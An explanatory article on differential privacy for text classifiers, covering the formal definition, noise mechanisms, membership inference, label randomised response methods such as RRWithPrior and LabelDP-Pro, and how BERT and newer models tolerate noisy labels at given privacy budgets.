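# Differential privacy for text classifiers: noise in labels, text and gradients, and what it costs in accuracy and F1

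## Private training data, BERT classifiers and the promise of differential privacy

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Developers train one on labelled texts, adjusting the model until its predictions match the labels. If those texts are medical messages, legal files or support chats, the finished model can reveal facts about the people who wrote them. Differential privacy limits this leak by bounding how much one person's data can change the probability of any output of a randomised procedure. Developers meet the bound by adding random noise somewhere between the raw text and the finished model. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006 for statistical databases. It is harder to apply to text, and researchers disagree about where to add the noise.

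Suppose a hospital wants software that picks out messages from patients who may be depressed. Its staff have labelled 10,000 past messages. One message reads "I haven't slept properly in weeks and nothing seems worth doing" and is labelled "depression: yes".

### How a BERT classifier learns from examples

The hospital would probably not train a model from scratch. It could start from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. A transformer is a neural network in which the representation of each word depends on all the other words in the text. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (Hu, Habernal and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the developers run the model over large collections of unlabelled text, where it learns to fill in words that they have hidden. In fine-tuning, the user continues adjusting the resulting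 parameters for a particular task.

To classify a message, the software first splits it into words and pieces of words and puts a special marker in front. The standard smaller version of BERT turns the marker and each word or piece into a vector of 768 numbers. The classifier uses only the marker's vector, which comes to represent the whole text. A small output layer computes a score for each label from this vector and converts the scores into probabilities. With two labels, this layer has about 1,500 parameters, compared with about 110 million in BERT itself.

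The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. At each training step, the software uses a small batch of examples to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and amount to move each parameter to lower the loss. It then moves all the parameters a little that way. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and fine-tuning often takes only two or three.

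### Membership inference

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the training examples more than on other texts. A membership inference attack uses this difference to try to tell whether a particular text was in the training set. A successful attack can do harm even when the attacker already has the text. If the hospital had trained its classifier only on messages from psychiatric patients, an attacker who learned that a message was in the training set would also learn that its writer was a psychiatric patient.

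In *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, Novak and Abusaqer (2026) credit Shokri and colleagues with formalising membership inference. They tested a simple version of the attack on DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, after fine-tuning it for three epochs on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The model reached 94.7% accuracy on held-out examples. The attack guesses that a text was in the training data if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. The average loss was 0.051 on training texts and 0.447 on outside texts. The attack's AUC was 0.58, which means that a random training text had a lower loss than a random outside text about 58% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 would be no better than chance. At the best threshold, the attack flagged training texts 13.7 percentage points more often than outside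 texts.

This is a modest leak, and the figure may overstate what the model retained about individual texts. All the outside texts came from the official validation set. The loss was only 0.234 on a held-out fifth of the original training set, which the model had not seen either. Part of the attack's success may therefore come from a difference between the two collections. However, an average can hide a few people whose texts are badly exposed. *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2022) cites work by Carlini and colleagues in which a neural model completely memorised a secret that was rare in its training text.

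Novak and Abusaqer found that stopping after two epochs cut the attack's best margin to 11.7 points with almost no loss of accuracy. This helps, but it does not bound what a better attack could achieve, and neither does deleting names. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, identified the medical record of the Massachusetts governor William Weld in data from which officials had removed names and addresses. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani recount in *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2025) that she bought voter records for Cambridge for $20 and found only one entry that matched the governor's sex, birth date and zip code.

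### What the definition guarantees

A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For now, neighbouring datasets are those that differ in a single record. M can be the whole training process, with the finished classifier as its output. When δ is zero, the condition is called pure differential privacy, or ε-differential privacy. ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy. The condition also holds with D and D′ swapped, so in the pure case the ratio of the two probabilities must lie between e^−ε and e^ε. If ε is also zero, the output cannot depend on the data, so privacy is perfect but the classifier is useless.

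The limit on output probabilities also limits what an observer can learn. An observer may try to decide whether the dataset was D, with the patient's message in it, or D′, without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of D against D′ after seeing an output equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of that output's probabilities under D and D′. Pure differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε, whatever else the observer knows and however much computing power they have.

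| ε | Most the odds can shift (e^ε) | A 50% suspicion can rise to | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1 times | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper bounds, and a real attacker may get nowhere near them. Still, at ε = 8 the definition alone rules out very little. Near and Darais (2023) report a consensus that budgets of 1 or less give strong protection in most cases. Their *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* was a draft, which the US standards agency NIST replaced with a final version in March 2025. Many deployments have used values between 1 and 20. Near and Darais cite experiments in which the larger values did not always protect people in practice, though they add that much depends on the situation.

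The second parameter, δ, is an allowance for failure and must be very small. A procedure that picks one of the hospital's 10,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's message with no noise satisfies the definition with δ = 1/10,000, even though it always exposes someone's message. Practitioners therefore set δ well below one divided by the number of records, and 10⁻⁵ is a common choice.

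The guarantee covers only what a person's own data add to the output. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a smoker in the early 1950s who joins a study showing that smoking causes lung cancer. His insurer might then raise his premiums. The study would have reached the same finding without him, so by this definition it did not violate his privacy, even if it harmed him. Similarly, a classifier that connects sleeplessness with depression would let anyone draw conclusions about a person who never wrote to the hospital. For text, Klymenko and colleagues describe the protection as plausible deniability, meaning that an attacker can still make inferences but cannot be sure that they reflect the original text.

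### Neighbours, noise and trust

Researchers define neighbouring datasets in two ways. Under the add-or-remove convention, the hospital's dataset of 10,000 messages has a neighbour with 9,999. Under the replacement convention, neighbouring datasets differ in one message and both have 10,000. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a pure budget of ε under the first convention guarantees only 2ε under the second. Two papers that both report ε = 4 may therefore describe different levels of protection.

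The same chaining applies to groups of records. If a patient wrote five of the messages, a pure budget of ε per message guarantees 5ε for the five together. With text, it is not obvious what a record is. Klymenko and colleagues ask whether the "database" is a collection of documents or a single document made up of words. Near and Darais give the example of an email that one person writes about another, where it is unclear whose privacy a release would violate.

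Once neighbouring inputs are defined, the amount of noise depends on sensitivity, the most a computed value can change between them. If the hospital counts its "depression: yes" labels, changing one label moves the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The average age of 10,000 patients, with ages between 0 and 100, has a sensitivity of 0.01.

The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is the sensitivity Δ divided by ε. For the label count at ε = 0.5, the scale is 2, which is also the average size of the error, so a true count of 400 might come out as 398 or 403. To prove ε-differential privacy, let the true counts on two neighbouring datasets be c and c′. The probability density of publishing a value r is proportional to exp(−ε|c − r|/Δ) for the first dataset and exp(−ε|c′ − r|/Δ) for the second. By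 the triangle inequality, the ratio of these densities is at most exp(ε|c − c′|/Δ), which is at most e^ε because c and c′ differ by at most Δ.

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise and gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For ε up to 1, a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ/ε is enough. For the single label count, this adds more noise than the Laplace mechanism does, with a standard deviation of 9.7 at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The Gaussian mechanism is better for long vectors because its noise depends on the straight-line distance one record can move the vector, while Laplace noise depends on the sum of the changes in all the coordinates. Suppose one record could shift each of the 768 numbers in a BERT vector by 1. The changes sum to 768, but the straight-line distance is only 27.7. At the same ε and δ, the Laplace scale would be 1,536 and the Gaussian standard deviation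 about 269. Either amount of noise would be far larger than the values in the vector, so methods that add noise to vectors or gradients usually limit the size of the vector or gradient first.

Composition is the rule that privacy budgets add up over repeated uses of the same data. Ten analyses of the hospital's messages at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1. This matters especially for fine-tuning, which uses every training example in every epoch. Simple addition gives an upper bound, and more precise accounting for Gaussian noise gives a smaller total.

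Post-processing a private output cannot weaken its privacy guarantee, as long as no one goes back to the raw data. Once the hospital has its noisy count, for example, it can round the number or turn it into a percentage without weakening the guarantee.

In the central model, a trusted party holds the raw data and adds noise to what it releases, as the hospital does with its count. In the local model, each person adds noise before sending anything, as when an app on the patient's phone scrambles her answer. The local model requires much less trust but is much less accurate. At ε = 0.5, a hospital holding all 10,000 labels can publish the share of patients labelled "yes" with an average error of 0.02 percentage points. If each patient instead uses randomised response, reporting the true answer with a set probability and a false one otherwise, the formulas in Fioretto and colleagues' chapter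 imply a typical error of about 2 percentage points, a hundred times larger.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

The noise makes the classifier perform worse, and how much worse depends on how one counts its mistakes. Suppose the hospital tests its classifier on 100 new messages, of which 10 really indicate depression.

| | Predicted "yes" | Predicted "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly "yes" (10) | 6 | 4 |
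| Truly "no" (90) | 6 | 84 |

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here 90 out of 100. Precision for "yes" is the share of "yes" predictions that are right, here 6 of 12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of real "yes" messages that the classifier finds, here 6 of 10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or about 0.55. The same calculation for the "no" class gives 0.94.

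Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, which here is 0.74. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all the classes and computes one F1 score from them. When every text has exactly one label, each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so micro-F1 equals accuracy, which here is 0.90. Micro-F1 and accuracy can differ when a text may have several labels.

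A program that answers "no" every time would also have an accuracy and micro-F1 of 0.90, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.47. The gap matters because noise tends to do the most damage where there are few examples. Near and Darais show private classifiers trained on US census data that were much more accurate for the majority race than for all other races combined, at every privacy budget they plotted. They compared groups of people rather than labels, but a rare label is vulnerable for a similar reason, since its signal is weaker relative to the same noise. On a well-balanced task the measures are nearly equal, as with DistilBERT on SST-2, where macro-F1 was 94.6% and accuracy was 94.7%.

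### Four places to put the noise

Noise can be added at any of four points as the patient's message goes into the model. The first is the label. The hospital leaves her text unchanged and, with some probability, changes "depression: yes" to "depression: no" before training. This gives label differential privacy, which protects only the labels and treats the texts as public. Its advocates intend it for tasks where outsiders can see the text anyway and only the label is private. It suits the hospital poorly because the message itself is private.

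Noise can also be added to the words, changing "slept" to "rested" and "weeks" to "months". Feyisetan and colleagues argue for this approach, and Hu and colleagues credit them with applying metric differential privacy to it. This is a weaker guarantee in which the allowed factor grows with the distance between two inputs, so the noise tends to replace a word with one of similar meaning. The patient's phone could make these replacements before sending the message.

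Du and colleagues favour perturbing the sentence representation. The phone, or whoever holds the text, runs the text through a model such as BERT and adds noise to the resulting vector, so the hospital would receive perturbed numbers and no readable sentence.

The last place to add noise is the gradient. Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues use versions of DP-SGD, as do most of the researchers in Hu and colleagues' survey who fine-tune BERT-style models privately. DP-SGD limits the size of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum at every training step. The hospital still sees the true message and label, and the guarantee applies to the model it releases, so anyone who steals the hospital's files can read the message as the patient wrote it.

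## Adding noise to the labels

The case for label differential privacy is strongest when the text is public and only the labels are private. Suppose a bank wants to predict from people's public posts which of them will fall behind on a loan. Only the bank knows who has missed a payment, so only the labels need protection. Adding noise to the posts would make the classifier worse and hide nothing. Hiding a label also requires far less noise than hiding a whole message, because a label takes one of a few values.

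Label differential privacy keeps the usual definition of differential privacy but counts two training sets as neighbours only if they contain the same texts and differ in the label of a single example. *LabelDP-Pro* (Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) credits Chaudhuri and Hsu with introducing the idea in 2011. The usual example is online advertising, where the company already knows which adverts a person saw, and the private fact is whether she went on to buy something (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*). *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) gives text examples, such as a client who fine-tunes a large model on another company's servers, sends it public social-media pages and wants to keep the labels secret from that company.

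### Randomised response

The standard way to protect a label is a method Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, four decades before differential privacy, for asking survey questions that people tend to evade. The respondent spins a pointer that the interviewer cannot see. With a known probability it lands on the statement "I belong to group A", and otherwise on "I do not belong to group A". The respondent says only whether the statement is true. Both members and non-members can answer "yes", so a "yes" does not prove which group the respondent belongs to.

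The interviewer can still estimate the size of the group. Suppose the pointer lands on the first statement 73.1% of the time and 30% of respondents are members. Then 73.1% of the members and 26.9% of the others say yes, or 40.8% of all respondents. Subtracting 26.9 points and dividing by 0.462, the difference between the two rates, gives 30%. The division also magnifies random error, here by about 2.2 times. The factor is (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), where ε is the privacy budget, and it rises to 4.1 at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 0.1. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses the same factor to correct a training loss computed from randomised labels.

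With K possible labels, randomised response reports the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and each of the other labels with probability 1/(e^ε + K − 1). To prove that this is ε-differentially private, let r be any reported label, and let y and y′ be any two true labels.

1. Pr[r | y] and Pr[r | y′] each equal either e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) or 1/(e^ε + K − 1).
2. The denominators are the same, so the ratio Pr[r | y]/Pr[r | y′] can only be e^ε, 1 or e^−ε.
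3. The ratio is therefore never more than e^ε, as the definition requires, with δ = 0.

The guarantee extends to a whole training set because the noise is drawn independently for each label. If two training sets differ in one label, the probabilities of all the other reported labels cancel, and only the ratio above remains.

| Number of labels | Blind guess | Label kept at ε = 0.5 | Label kept at ε = 1 | Label kept at ε = 3 |
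|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.355 | 0.475 | 0.870 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.125 | 0.514 |

With 20 possible labels and ε = 1, about seven in eight noisy labels are wrong. A classifier can still learn from them because the true label is e^ε ≈ 2.7 times as likely to appear as any particular wrong one. Among a thousand texts with the same true label, about 125 would keep it and about 46 would get each of the wrong labels.

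### Why one draw covers all the epochs

With randomised response, the bank randomises each label once, before training, and stores the result. Training never uses the true labels, so it counts as post-processing. The bank can train for any number of epochs, try different learning rates and later build a second classifier from the same stored labels, all without increasing ε. If it drew a fresh random label in each epoch, the privacy losses would add up under composition, and three epochs at ε = 1 would have a total budget of 3. An observer could then take the most frequent report as the likely true label.

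According to *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (2024), many learning algorithms can train on flipped labels with some tuning but no other changes. Each person can also flip her own label, so nobody else has to be trusted with the true one.

Unlike gradient noise, label noise also does not grow with the size of the model. Ghazi and colleagues proved this in 2021 for convex problems, which have no misleading local minima. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the extra loss from randomised labels is K/(ε√n) for K labels and n examples. The corresponding term for protecting texts and labels together is √p/(εn), where p is the number of parameters. With 10,000 examples, two labels and BERT's 110 million parameters, these come to 0.02/ε and 1.05/ε. But if the bank trains only the output layer, which has about 1,500 parameters, the second term falls to 0.004/ε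 and label noise is the worse choice. These are worst-case bounds, and fine-tuning all of BERT is not a convex problem, so they indicate a tendency but cannot predict a loss in accuracy.

### RRWithPrior and multi-stage training

Plain randomised response treats every label as equally plausible, which wastes probability. Suppose a news classifier has four labels, and a model has already read a headline about a football club and put the probabilities at 0.60 for sport, 0.30 for world news, 0.07 for business and 0.03 for science. There is little point in reporting "science" as often as "world news". Ghazi and colleagues' 2021 method, RRWithPrior, starts from such a list of probabilities, called the prior, and restricts the reports to the k most probable labels. For each k, it multiplies the probability of keeping a label among k options by the share of the prior that those options cover. It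 then picks the k with the highest product. At ε = 1 the calculation goes like this:

| k | Labels it may report | Chance of keeping the label | Prior covered | Chance that the report is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sport | 1.000 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| 2 | sport, world | 0.731 | 0.90 | 0.658 |
| 3 | sport, world, business | 0.576 | 0.97 | 0.559 |
| 4 | all four | 0.475 | 1.00 | 0.475 |

The method chooses k = 2. It applies two-way randomised response if the true label is sport or world news, and reports one of those two with equal probability if the true label is business or science. The expected share of correct reports rises from 47.5% to 65.8% at the same privacy budget.

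The privacy guarantee still holds because the choice of k depends only on the prior and never on the true label. If the true label is in the list of k labels, the mechanism reports it with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and each other label in the list with probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). If the true label is outside the list, the mechanism reports each label in the list with probability 1/k. Since 1/k lies between the other two probabilities, changing the true label changes the probability of any report by a factor of at most e^ε.

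Ghazi and colleagues also proved that, if the prior is correct, no other ε-private way of reporting a label is right more often. If a mechanism reports y with probability q(y) when y is true, ε-privacy requires it to report y with probability at least e^−ε · q(y) when any other label is true. The probabilities of all reports add up to 1, so for every true label y, q(y) plus e^−ε times the sum of the other labels' q values is at most 1. Maximising the chance of a correct report under these limits is a linear programme, so the maximum occurs at a corner of the permitted region. At each corner, some set of k labels has q equal to e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and the remaining labels have q equal to 0. For any given k, the best set holds the k most probable labels, so RRWithPrior finds the optimum by trying every k.

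A bank may have no prior to begin with. Multi-stage training builds one from the private labels themselves:

1. Split the training examples at random into parts, without looking at the labels.
2. Apply plain randomised response to the labels in the first part and train a model on the results.
3. Let this model predict label probabilities for each text in the second part, and use them as the prior when RRWithPrior randomises that part's labels.
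4. Train a new model on all the randomised labels so far, and repeat for any further parts.

The whole procedure uses a privacy budget of only ε, because the bank randomises each true label exactly once. The first model depends on the true labels only through their randomised versions, which are already differentially private.

Ghazi and colleagues tested mainly on images, with some film ratings but no text. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, training in two stages instead of one raised accuracy from 60.0% to 63.7% at ε = 1 and from 82.4% to 86.1% at ε = 2. At ε = 8 the second stage no longer helped, and both versions came within half a point of the 95.0% the network reached without privacy. The best earlier result for DP-SGD at ε = 8 was 73%, but its guarantee covered the pictures as well as the labels and defined neighbouring datasets by adding or removing an example,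 so the two budgets are not directly comparable. In one variant, Ghazi and colleagues obtained the prior by grouping similar pictures and adding a little noise to the label counts in each group, which worked well even at ε of 0.1 or less. The same could be done for text with BERT vectors.

The method is optimal in that it maximizes the chance that a single report is right, but that may not be the best goal when training a classifier on many reports. In the headline example, the best choice at ε = 0.5 is k = 1, so the method reports "sport" whatever the true label is. The report is then perfectly private but only repeats the model's guess. Across a training set, rare labels may hardly ever appear in the reports.

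*BlockRR* (Liu and Ding, 2026) presents a family of mechanisms that includes both plain randomised response and RRWithPrior. BlockRR divides the labels into a common group and a rare group. It keeps a common true label with one probability and a rare one with another, and it may also change a rare label into one of the l most common labels, each with a fixed chance. Setting l to 0 gives plain randomised response. Never reporting rare labels, and letting a rare true label change into any of the common ones, gives RRWithPrior. Two methods for numerical labels, where the task is to predict a quantity, are also special cases.

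Liu and Ding tested BlockRR on versions of CIFAR-10 in which four of the ten classes were rare. At ε = 1, on the less unbalanced version, BlockRR reached 55.1% accuracy against 53.7% for plain randomised response, a gap smaller than the run-to-run variation of more than two points in each figure. Plain randomised response did better on accuracy averaged over the classes, with 46.0% against 43.3%. At ε = 2, RRWithPrior's average over the classes was 50.1%, while plain randomised response reached 76.0%. When performance on rare labels matters, as it does for macro-F1, these results are a reason to prefer plain randomised response at these budgets.

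### Very small budgets

With ten labels and ε = 0.5, randomised response reports the true label 15.5% of the time and each wrong label 9.4% of the time. For small ε, this gap is roughly ε/K, where K is the number of labels. Among n similar examples, the right label therefore leads by about nε/K reports, while chance moves the counts by an amount proportional to √n. If ε is halved, the classifier needs four times as many examples for the lead to be as large relative to chance variation. The central model does much better here, because it adds noise once to a total, and the amount of noise doesn't grow with the number of examples.

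The method in *LabelDP-Pro* takes this central approach. It starts from DP-SGD, which protects the texts as well as the labels and so does more than label privacy requires. The method then removes part of the noise with the help of the public texts. At each training step it does the following:

1. Draw a random batch of examples, compute their gradients with the true labels, limit their size and add noise to the average, exactly as in DP-SGD.
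2. Draw a separate batch of texts without their labels. For each text, compute the gradient that each of the K possible labels would produce.
3. Find the weighted average of these candidate gradients that lies closest to the noisy gradient, and use it to update the model.

The projection in the third step works because the true gradient is an average of such candidates. Noise moves the gradient in all directions, and the projection removes the parts that no combination of labels could produce, which is most of them. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee because the projection uses only public texts and a gradient that is already private.

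The second batch has to be separate because projecting onto candidates from the same batch would reveal which examples were in it. DP-SGD's accounting computes a lower privacy loss when batches are random and an observer cannot tell whether a given example took part in the step. Reusing the batch would forfeit that reduction. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the version with a separate batch reached 91.1% accuracy at ε = 0.1, while the version that reused the batch, without the reduction, reached 65.9%.

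Ghazi and colleagues compared their method with several kinds of randomised response. The table shows accuracy for plain randomised response, two-stage training, DP-SGD and their method.

| Data | ε | Randomised response | Two stages | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 92.9% |
| MNIST | 2 | 96.7% | 96.8% | 93.8% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 10.0% | 35.8% | 36.9% | 40.2% |
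| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 17.0% | 60.9% | 43.5% | 44.8% |

Randomised response is at chance level for the smallest privacy budgets, but one of its variants starts to outperform the new method somewhere between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2. The new method also has drawbacks that are not in the table. Someone must hold all the true labels, the privacy guarantee has a nonzero δ, and the projection takes about 200 iterations at every training step.

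The privacy budget per label is often smaller than the budget per user, because one person often supplies several labels. In a test on advertising records with ten examples per user and a budget of 1 per user, randomised response had a budget of 0.1 per label. Its AUC was 0.605, compared with 0.768 for LabelDP-Pro and 0.824 without privacy. With only two examples per user and a budget of 5, randomised response did slightly better than LabelDP-Pro, with an AUC of 0.804 compared with 0.793.

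### Why BERT tolerates wrong labels

For text, the most useful evidence came from research on careless annotators. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) tested whether BERT needs special methods to cope with wrong labels. They used AG News (108,000 training articles in four topics) and IMDB (about 21,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative). They replaced a set share of the training labels with wrong ones, fine-tuned BERT and tested it on clean labels.

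When 70% of the AG News labels were wrong, with each wrong label equally likely, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 85.5%. The right label was still the most common, at 30% of the articles against 23.3% for each wrong one. Among 1,000 similar articles, the right label leads each wrong one by about 67 articles, nearly three times the typical random variation in that lead. Among 100 articles, the lead is about 7, roughly the same as the variation. AG News is large enough to have many similar articles to average over.

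The result depended on when training stopped. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Tänzer and colleagues divided BERT's training on noisy labels into three phases: fitting, settling and memorisation. The model first learns the pattern that most examples share and only later memorises individual wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the model version that did best on a validation set, which is data held out from training. When they instead trained until the loss stopped falling, accuracy on AG News with 70% wrong labels was only 43.8%.

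The validation set had the same share of wrong labels as the training set, since a developer with bad labels would have no clean ones to check against. This also helps privacy. If the bank used its true labels to decide when to stop training, that decision would depend on private data and the stated budget would not cover it. A randomised validation set needs no extra budget. The loss in accuracy compared with stopping on clean labels was usually under half a point up to moderate noise levels, and about 2 points at 70% noise.

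Zhu and colleagues also examined BERT's loss on each text when training stopped. The loss was low on most correctly labelled texts and high on most wrongly labelled ones, because BERT had learned the topics well enough for its predictions to differ from the wrong labels. The two groups overlapped little, so a threshold on the loss could separate them with an AUC above 0.90.

For the same reason, BERT gained little from correcting for label noise. One correction method adds a layer that converts the model's predictions into the noisy labels it should expect to see. This method is easy to use with randomised response because the flip probabilities are public. When Zhu and colleagues gave it the exact probabilities, it scored 83.9% on AG News with 70% uniform noise, slightly below BERT without correction.

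### From noise rates to privacy budgets

Uniform label noise of this kind is randomised response under another name. If each label is wrong with probability q and all the wrong labels are equally likely, the right label appears with probability 1 − q and each wrong one with probability q/(K − 1). The ratio of these two probabilities is e^ε, so

ε = ln((1 − q)(K − 1)/q).

With 70% noise and four labels, ε = ln(0.3 × 3/0.7), or about 0.25. At that budget, an observer who thinks two labels equally likely can become at most 56% sure of one of them. The budgets in this table come from applying the formula to Zhu and colleagues' noise rates. Their paper is not about privacy and gives no budgets, and it uses ε to mean the noise rate.

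| Data | Labels | Wrong labels | Equivalent ε | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, trained to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | none | – | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| AG News | 4 | 40% | 1.50 | 92.4% | 84.5% |
| AG News | 4 | 60% | 0.69 | 89.5% | 61.6% |
| AG News | 4 | 70% | 0.25 | 85.5% | 43.8% |
| IMDB | 2 | none | – | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| IMDB | 2 | 20% | 1.39 | 92.1% | 86.3% |
| IMDB | 2 | 40% | 0.41 | 85.9% | 65.1% |
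| IMDB | 2 | 45% | 0.20 | 80.1% | 59.0% |

On AG News, a privacy budget of 0.69, which is strong protection by the usual standard, lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The IMDB results at the two highest noise levels were less reliable, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 4.1 points over five runs.

These results are very different from the image results, where randomised response scored no better than chance at ε = 0.5. The signal in the labels was almost equally strong in both cases. The correct label was 6.7 percentage points more likely than each wrong one on AG News at 70% noise, and 6.1 points more likely on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5. AG News has about twice as many examples, and BERT is pre-trained on a large amount of text. But pre-training cannot be the whole explanation, because randomised response also failed at ε = 0.5 when Ghazi and colleagues trained on pre-learned image representations.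 Early stopping may account for much of the rest, since BERT's advantage on AG News mostly disappears without it.

The privacy that a noise rate provides depends on the number of possible labels. Twenty per cent of wrong labels gives ε = 1.39 with two possible labels, 2.48 with four and 4.33 with twenty. With more possible labels, the same noise is spread over more alternatives and hides the true label less well.

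### Noise that protects nobody

The formula applies only if every wrong label is equally likely and the noise doesn't depend on the text. Zhu and colleagues also tested single-flip noise, which sometimes changes a label to one particular other label. This is the same as randomised response when there are two labels, but with more than two it gives no differential privacy at any noise rate. If "sport" sometimes becomes "world news" but never "business", anyone who sees "business" knows that the true label was not "sport". The ratio between the probabilities of seeing "business" under the two true labels, "business" and "sport", is therefore infinite.

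Noise that depends on the text lowers accuracy much more than random noise does. Zhu and colleagues used news headlines in two West African languages, Hausa and Yorùbá, with labels that came from simple word lists. A headline that named an African country, for example, would get the label "Africa". About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and BERT's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 47.0%. On AG News, making 60% of the labels wrong at random lowered accuracy by only 4.9 points. The Hausa set was also far smaller, with about 2,000 training headlines, which explains some of the difference. But the kind of noise seems to matter too. BERT's losses on correct and wrong labels were much harder to tell apart than under random noise, probably because the mistakes followed words in the headlines and BERT could learn the mistaken rule. Randomised response adds noise independently of the text, so there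 is no such rule to learn.

Real labels contain harmful, text-dependent mistakes even before anyone adds noise for privacy. A bank that randomises its labels adds harmless errors to the ones already there.

### Newer transformers and recent tests

Most recent experiments with wrong labels on transformers were not about privacy. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* flipped labels in positive and negative Yelp reviews. With 20% of the labels flipped, equivalent to ε = 1.39, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.7% for GPT-2 and from 94.4% to 90.7% for Qwen2, which has half a billion parameters. With 40% flipped, or ε = 0.41, GPT-2 fell to 75.5% and Qwen2 to 57.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, still reached 85.1%, but it also scored higher with 30% of the labels wrong than with none, so single figures deserve little weight. BERT lost only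 8 points on IMDB with 40% of the labels wrong, which shows that tolerance for wrong labels varies considerably between models and training recipes.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested a classifier built on ModernBERT-large, a newer relative of BERT. They trained it on 2,818 short messages written and labelled by a language model, with between 3 and 12 possible answers in most tasks. The classifier reached 86.9% without added noise. Replacing 10% of the labels at random made no detectable difference, while replacing 20% lowered the score by 3.4 points and 40% lowered it by 8.7. Each noise rate corresponds to a range of privacy budgets because the number of answers varied. At 40% noise, ε is 1.1 for a question with three answers and 2.8 for one with twelve. BERT lost about as much on AG News at ε = 0.25, but with nearly forty times as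 many examples. Strong label privacy will reduce performance much more on small datasets.

Khan and Misri also replaced labels with the wrong answer that a clean model was most likely to confuse with the right one. At a rate of 20%, this lowered the score by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from random replacement. This method provides no privacy because each label has a single fixed substitute. Each noisy result comes from one training run, and the same generator produced the training and test messages.

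Label privacy can also protect the preference labels used to train current language models. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to favour those answers, but a preference can reveal someone's politics or religion. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies two-way randomised response to each choice before it reaches the training algorithm, which protects people even from the developer.

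*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports one of the few direct comparisons on large models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B were fine-tuned to predict how a population answers questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs and values. The label was the median answer to each question. The paper compares plain randomised response, DP-SGD and the exponential mechanism, which picks an answer at random, strongly favouring answers that more people gave.

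Qi and colleagues measured error as the average distance between the predicted and true answers, as a share of the answer scale. Without privacy, Qwen3.5's error was 0.092. The lowest errors with privacy were 0.089 for randomised response (ε = 16), 0.129 for the exponential mechanism (ε = 32) and 0.145 for DP-SGD (ε = 513), all at very large budgets. In the figures for both models, randomised response did best at most budgets but matched ordinary training only from roughly ε = 5 to 10 upwards. As Qi and colleagues point out, at ε = 9 and with four possible answers, randomised response is expected to change less than one of their 1,500 labels, so it matches ordinary training there mainly because it adds almost no noise.

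A second test, in which the models learned to reproduce the spread of opinion in different countries, is more informative at small privacy budgets. The similarity between model and population was 0.686 before fine-tuning and 0.843 after ordinary fine-tuning. Randomised response reached 0.748 at ε = 1, about two fifths of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.836 at ε = 5, nearly all of it.

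In the World Values Survey test, Qi and colleagues had a language model reword each question 20 times and gave every version the same answer. Their formula draws the noise separately for each row, so each answer goes through randomised response 20 times. By composition, its total budget is 20ε, and anyone who saw the noisy training set could guess the true answer by taking the most common report. Drawing the noise once per question and copying the result to all 20 versions would restore the stated budget, but a wrong draw would then make all 20 labels wrong.

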